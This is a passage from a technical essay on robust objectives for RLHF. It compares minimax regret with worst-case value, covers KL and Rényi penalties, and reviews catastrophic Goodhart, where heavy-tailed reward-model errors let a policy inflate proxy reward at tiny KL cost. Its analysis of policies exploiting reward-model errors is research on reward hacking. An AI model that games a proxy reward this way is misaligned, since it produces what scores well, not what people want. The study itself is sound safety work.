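The first term depends on the reward but not on $\pi$. Minimizing worst-case regret is therefore the same as maximizing worst-case value after shifting each candidate reward by its own constant, so that the best policy for that reward scores zero. The shift can change which reward is worst for a given policy, although each reward's best policy stays the same. Human comparisons can't determine these constants, which is why Liu and colleagues subtracted the reward of a baseline policy.

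### What the benchmark changes

The choice matters most when some situations are bad for every policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. A policy that always goes to the corner does well on average but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that maximizes regret selects mazes where this happens, because a better policy would have found the cheese. An adversary that minimizes reward can instead choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. Under most training conditions, about 80% of the mazes collected by the reward-minimizing adversary were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, and the resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. These experiments assume that the reward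 for finding the cheese is correct, whereas in RLHF the reward is uncertain.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also remove the penalty that worst-case value adds. Suppose a decision $\theta$ earns $2\theta m - \theta^2$, where $m$ is an unknown mean, estimated at 1 but possibly off by 0.2. The worst-case value subtracts $0.4|\theta|$, a lasso-style penalty that lowers the best decision from 1 to 0.8. The regret is $(\theta - m)^2$, so its worst case is smallest at $\theta = 1$, the same decision as with no robustness. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that the regret-robust and non-robust decisions match at every radius for losses that are jointly quadratic in the decision and the data and strictly convex in the decision, when the Wasserstein ball is of type 2 or higher. For other smooth losses with a unique best nominal decision,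 a small radius typically moves the value-robust decision in proportion to the radius and the regret-robust decision by much less.

When the loss has kinks, worst-case regret and worst-case value can shift the policy in opposite directions. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the ambiguity set is a type-2 ball of radius 10.

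| What the newsvendor optimizes | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Optimizing worst-case profit reduces the newspaper order and gains only 0.21 in the worst case. Optimizing worst-case regret increases the order, because a missed sale costs 1.90 and an unsold newspaper costs only 0.10.

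### Two answers for the same uncertain rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply worst-case regret to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start with a Wasserstein ball of distributions over rewards. Expected reward is linear in the rewards, so only each response's average reward matters, and the ball becomes a limit on the errors in those averages. In the version they implement, the absolute errors for each prompt sum to at most $\delta$.

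For worst-case value, the adversary takes the whole budget from the most likely response, which leaves

$$\langle \pi, \hat r \rangle - \delta \max_i \pi_i.$$

This is the largest-probability penalty, which is the dual norm for this set. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) derives the same family of norm penalties for tasks with many steps. The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, but not on whether the policy's likely responses are the ones the proxy ranks highest.

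For worst-case regret, suppose the adversary wants response $i$ to be the one the policy should have given. Raising its reward by one unit adds $1 - \pi_i$ to the regret. Lowering the reward of another response $j$ adds only $\pi_j$, which can't be larger. So the adversary spends the whole budget on raising $\hat r_i$, and the worst-case regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i) - \langle \pi, \hat r \rangle.$$

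A response with a high proxy reward and too little probability attains the maximum. The maximum stays at or below a level $t$ only if each response has a probability of at least $(\hat r_i - t)/\delta$ whenever that number is positive. The best policy gives every response except the top one exactly this minimum, and gives the top response the rest. Lowering $t$ reduces the maximum but moves probability to responses with lower proxy rewards. This stops being worthwhile when the gaps between the top reward and the other rewards above $t$ add up to more than $\delta$, and becomes impossible once the minimum probabilities add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling solution.

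Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta = 0.5$. The minimum probabilities add up to 1 at $t = 0.65$. B then has a probability of $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$, and A has the remaining 0.7.

| Policy | Proxy return | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (best worst-case value) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (best worst-case regret) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

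By the regret criterion, the 50/50 policy is worse than not hedging. If A's true reward is 1.5, the 50/50 policy earns 0.35 less than the policy that always gives A. The 70/30 policy has a regret of 0.21 whether the adversary raises A's reward or B's.

The difference is even clearer if each reward can be off by 0.2 independently. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, the policy that maximizes worst-case value still always gives the first response. Wang and colleagues show that regret under independent errors works like regret under a total budget of twice the limit on each error. That budget is 0.4 here, and the policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives the first response only 62.5% of the time.

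Minimizing worst-case regret doesn't always lead to hedging, however. Suppose the top response has a proxy reward of 1 and its competitors each have 0.9, with $\delta = 0.5$ again. If there is only one competitor, the best policy gives it a probability of 0.4. If there are six or more, their gaps from the top reward add up to more than 0.5, and the best policy always gives the top response. Maximizing worst-case value would spread probability evenly over the top response and all its competitors, even if there were a hundred. A language model has an enormous number of nearly equal responses to most prompts, so minimizing worst-case regret leads to hedging among them only if $\delta$ is enormous too. Wang and colleagues accept that the budget has to grow with the number of possible responses.

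### When the proxy ranks responses correctly, and when it doesn't

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the proxy, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy at the same $\delta$. This holds however wrong the sizes of the proxy rewards are. If the true rewards in the example are 1, 0.1 and 0, the regret policy earns 0.73 and the value policy 0.55. The proof shows that, for every $k$, the regret policy gives the top $k$ responses at least as much total probability as the value policy does.

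But if the proxy's ranking is right, always giving the top response earns 1, which is more than either policy earns. The theorem therefore shows that the regret-robust policy gives up less than the value-robust policy when neither kind of robustness was needed.

If the ranking is wrong, the value policy can earn more than the regret policy. Suppose the true rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The errors add up to 0.4, so this reward is inside the ambiguity set, and the value policy earns 0.90 while the regret policy earns 0.86. With more responses, a few ranking errors need not reverse the result. Errors near the top, which RLHF tends to exploit, matter most because the two policies put their probability there.

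Wang and colleagues also compare upper bounds on each policy's loss relative to the best policy available. The bound for worst-case value depends on how well the reward model's training data cover what the best policy does, while the bound for worst-case regret depends on how the best policy differs from other policies that could plausibly be best. They argue that the regret bound can be tighter because behavior the policies share cancels out. But it can also be much looser. Suppose A makes up 90% of the data and B 10%, and always giving A is truly best. The coverage factor for value is then $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$, but if always giving B could also plausibly be best, the factor for regret is $1/0.1 = 10$.

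### From the formula to a reward bonus

Differentiating the regret objective with respect to the policy's probabilities gives the gradient used for training. It is the ordinary gradient with a bonus of $\delta$ added to the reward of whichever response has the highest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. If the policy always gives A, the bonus goes to B and raises its reward from 0.8 to 1.3, so training shifts probability toward B. At 70/30, A and B tie for the bonus.

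A language model has too many possible responses to list them all and find the one that should get the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They spread the bonus smoothly over many responses instead of giving it all to one, and a temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly it is spread. They estimate each response's share from the sampled group.

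This method only approximates the theory. The water-filling policy assumes the model can choose its probabilities for each prompt independently, but a network shares its weights across prompts. The smooth maximum can differ from the exact one by up to $\tau \log n$ for $n$ possible responses. For 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 2,900 at the temperature of 2 used in the experiments, which is too large to be informative. The closed-form solution also assumes a fixed budget, but the best version of the method increases the budget as the policy moves away from the initial model, based on a bound that links reward error to KL divergence.

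The largest departure concerns the probabilities. The probability of any complete response is tiny, so the method uses each response's share $p_k$ of the total probability of the $G$ sampled responses, along with a rescaled budget $\tilde\delta$. The bonus for response $k$ is

$$\tilde\delta\, G\, w_k\, p_k, \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{p_k} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_k - \tilde\delta p_k}{\tau}\right),$$

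where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. With 16 equally likely responses, equal rewards, $\tilde\delta = 40$ and $\tau = 2$, every response gets a bonus of 2.5. Now make one of them a million times less likely than the others. It takes almost all the weight, but its own share is tiny, so every bonus falls below 0.0001. Over 128 tokens, a factor of a million requires each token to be only about 10% less likely on average, which is an ordinary difference between sampled responses. If the code follows the published formula, the bonus should nearly vanish for many prompts, and it is unclear how it could then have much effect on training.

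### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained the small open language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used one reward model as the proxy and a larger, held-out one, which was never used to update the policy, as a stand-in for the true reward. The two models ranked 85.7% of response pairs the same way. The table shows each method's highest score on the held-out model, measured as an improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older standard method that trains a second network to predict rewards.

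| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, single winner | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

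Both regret methods did much better than worst-case value, which did worse than either standard method, PPO or GRPO. This supports the claim that protecting absolute value is too cautious here. The evidence that regret improves on ordinary training is weaker. The single-winner version, which is closest to the exact formula, scored below both standard methods. Only the smooth version beat them, after a search over five budget coefficients and four temperatures. The held-out model also guided the tuning and labeled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the proxy, so it was not fully independent of training.

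Wang and colleagues also point to the small gap between proxy and held-out rewards under the smooth version. That comparison means little, because the two reward models may use different scales.

The paper repeats the benchmark with proxies of different quality. The methods performed similarly with 95.2% agreement, but with 73.6%, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more. The paper describes the regret method's improvement as clearest at the intermediate quality level. The ranking theorem doesn't explain this pattern, since it applies when the proxy's ranking is completely right.

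The most important missing comparison is with the KL penalty, whose coefficient was zero in every run, so the results can't show whether regret robustness beats the most familiar regularizer, even for this small model. Wang and colleagues omit the penalty partly because some recent large-scale training runs succeeded without it. They also argue that the penalty only limits how far a policy can exploit a wrong proxy, while their bonus corrects the reward. But the KL-penalized objective has the same gradient as ordinary training on its worst-case reward, $\hat r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Both methods adjust the proxy reward using the policy's own probabilities, and neither adds information about what people want.

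### Whether the bonus is itself a regularizer

Unlike the earlier penalties, the exact regret term depends on the proxy rewards as well as the policy. It can still be seen as a regularizer because, once the reward model is fixed, it is a convex function of the policy, like the KL penalty, and training adds it to the same expected reward.

It can even give the same policy as a regularizer that ignores them. In the three-response example, subtracting $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|\pi\|^2$ from the proxy return, with the Euclidean norm, also gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) solves this penalized problem in general by subtracting a threshold from every scaled reward and setting negative results to zero. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) uses a penalty of this kind in reinforcement learning. The penalized solution matches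 the regret policy whenever the minimum probabilities add up to 1 before further hedging starts to raise worst-case regret. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and $\delta = 0.8$, hedging raises worst-case regret before the minimum probabilities reach that total. The squared penalty then gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, while the regret policy always gives the first response.

Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, found a similar overlap for linear models that predict several outputs at once. They allow the data distribution to shift by a type-2 Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$ and measure regret, which is how much worse a model does than the best linear model for the shifted data. When there are at least as many inputs as outputs, minimizing worst-case loss can be suboptimal for worst-case regret by a factor that grows with the square root of the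 number of outputs. This happens because noise that no model can predict adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it cancels out of regret but still affects which model has the lowest worst-case loss.

In this problem, minimizing worst-case regret achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Ordinary least squares with a penalty of $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared largest singular value of the weights achieves the same rate and is simpler to compute. For language models, the corresponding test would compare the regret bonus with a KL or squared-probability penalty tuned just as thoroughly.

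## What a robustness guarantee covers once the objective is a penalty

When a robust objective reduces to a penalized one, a policy's true performance is at least its penalized value, provided the truth lies in the ambiguity set. This follows from the definition of a worst case. Brekelmans and colleagues use "robustness" in this sense and claim nothing stronger. The guarantee's usefulness depends on whether the penalty would provide it without the adversary, and on how likely the truth is to lie in the set.

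### The KL guarantee without an adversary

Let $g(y) = \hat r(y) - r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. For every policy and every $\beta > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard tool of probability theory. It is also the guarantee for the KL penalty, rearranged, with the constant $c$ as its last term. The proof moves the KL divergence to the left and uses the fact that an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

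$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta}}{\pi}\right] \le \beta\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta}}{\pi}\right] \le \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big].$$

No adversary or ambiguity set appears, so the penalty had this guarantee all along.

The direct proof also shows that $\beta$ need not be the coefficient used in training. A developer can train with any coefficient, or with none, then measure the KL divergence and apply the bound with whichever $\beta$ makes it smallest. If the errors under the reference policy are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, and the smallest bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

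The bound can be quite accurate. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 5.91 for 1,000 responses. At that divergence, the bound allows an average error of 3.4 standard deviations, and the true figure for purely random errors is about 3.2. But the bound grows with the divergence. The best run in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which had no KL penalty, ended at a KL divergence of 32.5, where Gaussian errors could average up to 8 standard deviations.

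### Errors too extreme for the KL penalty

The last term of the bound is infinite at every $\beta$ if the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call the distribution of $X$ heavy-tailed if $P(X > x)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every $t > 0$.

Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability $10^{-6}$, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the reference, but its average proxy reward is 100 higher than the reference's. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty subtracts only 0.08 from that gain.

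A policy can exploit larger errors with even less KL divergence. Each policy in the table adds 100 to the average proxy reward by giving an overrated response with probability 100 divided by the size of the error. The last two columns show the policy's KL divergence when the reference probability of an error of size $t$ has a heavy tail, $t^{-3/2}$, and when it has a light tail, $e^{-t}$.

| Size of the error | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
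|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1% | 0.08 | 99.9 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 100.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They raise the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. The KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/P(X>t))$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ for a heavy tail. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small KL divergence, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

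The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A run that samples 100,000 responses to a prompt has only a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million response, although milder errors of the same type could lead the policy toward it. They worry more about the case where developers hold the KL divergence at a target. Making a rare exploit more extreme then raises the proxy reward without increasing the divergence, while improving ordinary responses does increase it.

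### What the tails of real reward models look like

A language model has finitely many possible responses up to a given length, so strictly speaking its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, the question is whether scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences didn't find one that would raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. A policy that output the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that the scores are consistent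 with light-tailed errors, though this is an inference because they didn't measure the errors themselves.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six leading reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. For one of the reward models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they tested how well different distributions fit the scores of incorrect responses. A normal distribution passed on 9% of the problems they checked, as did a heavier-tailed Student distribution, but a skewed normal distribution passed on 41%, so the scores are more lopsided than heavy-tailed.

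Light tails are not enough to make strong selection safe, however. Yano and colleagues found that correct responses usually had higher average scores, while incorrect ones often had more variable scores. In a small sample the higher average decides which response wins, and in a large one the variability does. For normal scores, the best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one at roughly $n^*$ responses, where

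$$\log n^* = \tfrac12 \left(\frac{m}{s}\right)^2,$$

Here $m$ is how much higher correct responses score on average than wrong ones, and $s$ is how much larger the standard deviation of the scores is for wrong responses. If $m = 1.5$ and $s = 0.5$, then $n^*$ is about 90, and more selection beyond that makes the chosen answer worse.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for true rewards that vary continuously. It considers choosing the response with the highest proxy score from ever larger samples, when the proxy's errors are independent of a bounded true reward. With Gaussian errors, the true reward of the chosen response keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually becomes no better than that of a random choice. But if the errors vary most among bad responses, even Gaussian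 errors can make the chosen response worse than a random one. In one such simulation, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly and still failed.

Kwa and colleagues also assume that errors are independent of true reward when they prove that light-tailed errors let true reward rise without limit. They give an example without independence in which true reward stays bounded. True reward is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true reward between −1 and 1, where it is noisy but unbiased. The highest proxy scores then go to responses in that range with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, true reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the better responses in that range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, stronger selection soon stops improving true reward.

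The Donsker–Varadhan bound holds in all these light-tailed cases. It limits the average error, but the error can still grow faster than the true reward.

It is less clear how often selection backfires in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few failures, all in code generation, but those tests used only 32 responses per prompt. In a second experiment, with 256 responses per math problem, one reward model failed when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked when choosing the best of 4 responses and was 6 points lower when choosing the best of 256. No model clearly failed when given both questions and answers.

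### What a stronger penalty would cover

A chi-squared penalty needs less from the errors. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that gives the variance penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g)\;\chi^2(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The bound only requires the error to have finite variance. In the one-in-a-million example, the standard deviation of the error is 10 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100, so the bound is 100, which is exactly what the exploit gains. A penalty on this divergence would penalize the exploit, whereas the KL penalty barely does. But the heavy tail in the table has infinite variance, and the chi-squared divergence of the three policies falls from 100 to 10 to 1, so this penalty also fails when the tail is extreme enough.

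The Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence at order 1 and $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting this divergence at any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, for heavy tails that shrink like $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta < 1$. The Donsker–Varadhan argument fails for these tails because the exponential average is infinite.

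Zhang and colleagues tested this by making a proxy heavy-tailed, because they too regard common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which keeps the ranking of responses, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. But the comparison favors the Rényi penalties because the coefficient was 1 for every penalty, including KL. The Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the Rényi runs also had a larger penalty on any given policy. A larger KL coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

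### Coverage

Even when errors are mild, the guaranteed value can be low. The penalized value of a good policy falls with its distance from the reference, so the guarantee is weak if the reference policy rarely gives good responses. For any policy $\pi'$ that one might have wanted instead, applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound twice shows that the optimal penalized policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\mathrm{true}}] - 2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - c - c',$$

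where $c'$ is the same constant as $c$ but for underestimates. If $\pi'$ always gives one excellent response, its KL divergence is the log of one over that response's reference probability. With Gaussian errors and the best choice of $\beta$, the optimal penalized policy may fall short by up to 6 standard deviations of the error if the reference gives the response 1% of the time, and by 10.5 if it gives it once in a million times.

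Poor coverage is far more damaging without an assumption about tails. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measures coverage by $C$, the average of $\pi'/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the best policy $\pi'$. For a single best response, $C$ is one over its reference probability. The paper's bound on the shortfall requires only a finite average squared error, but it multiplies the error's typical size by $\sqrt{C-1}$. This factor is about 10 for a 1% response and 1,000 for a one-in-a-million response. A second term multiplies the error by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the chosen policy has moved from the reference.

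Hsu and colleagues also estimate the tail of the reward scores for each prompt and find that it varies widely. But they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to a fixed maximum, which is nearly the opposite of the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues describe. This variation is therefore not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

The comparisons used to train the reward model must also cover the reference policy's responses, because both bounds average the error over those responses. If the comparisons came from other language models, high accuracy on them doesn't limit that average.

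### Sets that change with the policy

The KL penalty on a single response implies a set of rewards that is fixed once the developer chooses the reference policy and $\beta$. In some other reductions, the set depends on the policy. In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem for entropy regularization, the limit on the adversary sums a term over the states the policy visits. They note that the adversary can therefore see which states the policy visits before changing the rewards.

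This kind of guarantee can stop applying during training, even if the proxy and the true reward stay the same. Suppose the two rewards differ only in one room, where each step adds 2 to the sum, and the limit is 5. If a policy spends one step there, the sum is 2, so the true reward is in the policy's set. If further training leads the policy to spend four steps there, the sum is 8 and the guarantee no longer applies. Comparing two policies is also harder, because each has a worst case over its own set. The policy with the better worst case may be worse under every reward that the two sets share.

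A robustness guarantee can be empty if the set of rewards depends on the policy. For any penalty $\Omega$, the set for $\pi$ can be defined to contain every reward whose average under $\pi$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \Omega(\pi)$. The worst case over this set equals the penalized value by definition, so even a bonus for moving away from the reference policy would be "robust" in this sense. A fixed set of rewards restricts which penalties are possible. The worst case over it is a minimum of linear functions of the policy, so the implied penalty must be convex, which rules out a bonus for KL divergence.

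For the KL penalty, the problem partly returns in tasks with many steps, because Brekelmans and colleagues' derivation then averages the penalty on the adversary over the states that the policy visits. This dependence on the policy disappears if the KL penalty instead compares how often the policy and a fixed reference visit each state and take each action there. For a language model, treating the complete response as one action also removes the dependence.

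The uncertainty set needs to change with the policy only if the rewards themselves respond to the policy, for example because raters' standards change as they see its output. Wang and colleagues give a broader reason for a changing set: training moves the policy toward responses on which the reward model has to extrapolate, so the relevant error depends on the policy. This is true of the average error, but the Donsker–Varadhan bound already accounts for the shift in that average through the KL divergence. The error on each response stays the same as long as the reward model and people's preferences do.

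### Where the radius comes from

The condition is easier to believe when data can show how large the ambiguity set has to be, as they can for sampling error. The obvious approach, making a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, is impractical. Wu and colleagues explain in their work on linear models that with $n$ inputs and $N$ examples, the radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/\max(2,n)}$. With 100 inputs and a million examples, that factor is 0.87.

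Blanchet, Kang and Murthy use a weaker requirement. They make the ball just large enough that, with a chosen probability, the truly best decision is among those that are optimal for some distribution inside the ball. The radius then shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, a factor of 0.001 for a million examples, but the rule is exact only in the limit of infinite data. Wu and colleagues prove bounds with the same rate that hold for any finite sample, for Wasserstein balls of every order and for many measures of risk besides the average loss. They can do this because a linear model uses only one weighted sum of the inputs.

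With many inputs, a ball that small usually doesn't contain the true distribution. Duchi and Namkoong's chi-squared ball doesn't contain it at any radius if the population includes a single case that is missing from the training set. Their bound on the population loss still holds, because the penalty covers the sampling error. So the guarantees for the best-justified radii don't depend on the ball containing the true distribution.

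These radii cover only sampling error, however, and not a bias that all the raters share.

Developers more often try several radii and keep the one with the best validation score. This is a sensible way to get good performance on data like the validation data, and it provides a guarantee. With 10,000 validation examples and losses between 0 and 1, a single model's true average loss is at most 0.012 above its validation average, with 95% confidence. Choosing the best of 20 radii increases that margin only to 0.017. But the guarantee comes from the validation set, so it would also hold for 20 settings of any other regularizer.

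The developer loses the claim about other distributions. The chosen radius no longer reflects a belief about how much the world might differ from the data. Validation can also select a radius of zero even when large shifts are likely, because protecting against a shift usually lowers performance on data that haven't shifted.

Tuning does less harm to the KL guarantee, because the Donsker–Varadhan bound holds for every policy and every $\beta$ at once, however the developer chose the training coefficient. The developer still has to know how large the reward model's errors are under the reference policy.

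### Using the condition as a checklist

A defender of robust objectives can reply that every guarantee has conditions, and that stating them shows a developer what to check. For the KL penalty, the developer would need to check only the final KL divergence and the upper tail of the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses.

Some recent work on selection turns the second item into a procedure. Gui and colleagues label a set of responses as right or wrong and check whether the proxy's top-ranked responses are better than average. If not, the method uses half of the data to set a cap on the number of responses to choose from and the other half to test whether the cap helps. This was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. Yano and colleagues' version needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with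 the higher mean represents correct responses, and stops sampling when the other is about to catch up. It improved accuracy where selection had been making results worse and, as expected, not elsewhere.

However, sampling can't reliably estimate the constant $c$. Gui and colleagues prove that a set of $N$ responses gives almost no information about flaws much rarer than one in $N$. Suppose a reward model overrates one in a million responses by 3 and is otherwise perfect. With $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ is 1.6, which could easily cancel the apparent gain from training. A developer who examines 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the flaw and so estimating $c$ as zero.

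The developer therefore needs a reason besides the sample to rule out extreme errors. One such reason, given by Kwa and colleagues, is that a bounded reward can't produce catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, and a flaw that affects one response in a million contributes at most 0.002 to $c$. But the bound has to suit the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would remove its incentive to limit the size of its largest losses.

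## Whether the implied adversary explains anything

When a reduction is exact, the robust objective and the penalized objective have the same value for every policy. Knowing the adversary therefore doesn't help us predict anything about the trained policy beyond what the penalty already implies. The adversary could still help a developer choose a better penalty, or explain why a penalty works. The case for explanation is weaker, because almost any penalty has a corresponding adversary.

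### How little it takes to have an adversary

The theorem of Husain and colleagues gives an adversary for every concave objective that meets a mild continuity condition. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 times the probability that a response contains a question mark. This penalty is linear in the policy, so the objective stays concave and the theorem applies. The adversary's only useful move is to lower the reward of every response with a question mark by 0.1. The trained policy is therefore "robust" to a change in reward that nobody has any reason to expect.

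Husain and colleagues extend the label to Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. In the exact problem, these values must equal the reward plus the best value available in the next state. Deep Q-learning only penalizes differences between the two, because a neural network can't match the values exactly. Husain and colleagues interpret this penalty as another form of robustness to changed rewards. For the usual squared error, which penalizes differences in both directions, their theorem gives only a bound.

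Concavity rules out some choices, such as a bonus for moving away from the reference policy, but it doesn't distinguish penalties that address likely errors from those that don't.

Eysenbach and Levine proved a converse in 2019. For any set of rewards, maximum entropy learning on some single reward produces a policy with the best worst case over that set. They first solve the robust problem to get a policy $\pi^*$, then use $\log \pi^*$ as the reward. The entropy-regularized objective becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

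That argument doesn't require $\pi^*$ to be robust. A policy that gives the worst response 90% of the time is also the maximum entropy policy for its own log probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that finding the right reward requires robust optimization first. They also leave open whether other regularizers with a unique solution would work equally well.

They do offer an approximate method that avoids solving the robust problem in advance. It searches for a reward $r$ that satisfies

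$$\sum_a e^{r(a) - r'(a)} \le 1$$

for every reward $r'$ the developer is worried about, and chooses the one with the highest guaranteed value. They tried it on ten problems, each with five options and five possible rewards. On average it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for optimizing the lowest reward of each option. This is a real use of the connection, but a linear program can solve problems of that size exactly.

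### One policy, several adversaries

Adding a constant to an objective never changes the best policy, but it can change the implied adversary completely. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform reference differ by the constant $\beta \log n$ for $n$ responses. The table compares them when $\beta = 1$ and the proxy rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B.

| | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
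| Best policy | A 73.1% of the time | A 73.1% of the time |
| Worst-case change to A's reward | −0.380 | +0.313 |
| Worst-case change to B's reward | +0.620 | +1.313 |
| Both rewards after the change | 0.620 | 1.313 |
| Lowest reward the adversary can give A | Just above 0.307 | Just above 1 |
| Original reward in the set | Yes | No |
| Effect of a larger $\beta$ on the set | Grows | Shrinks |

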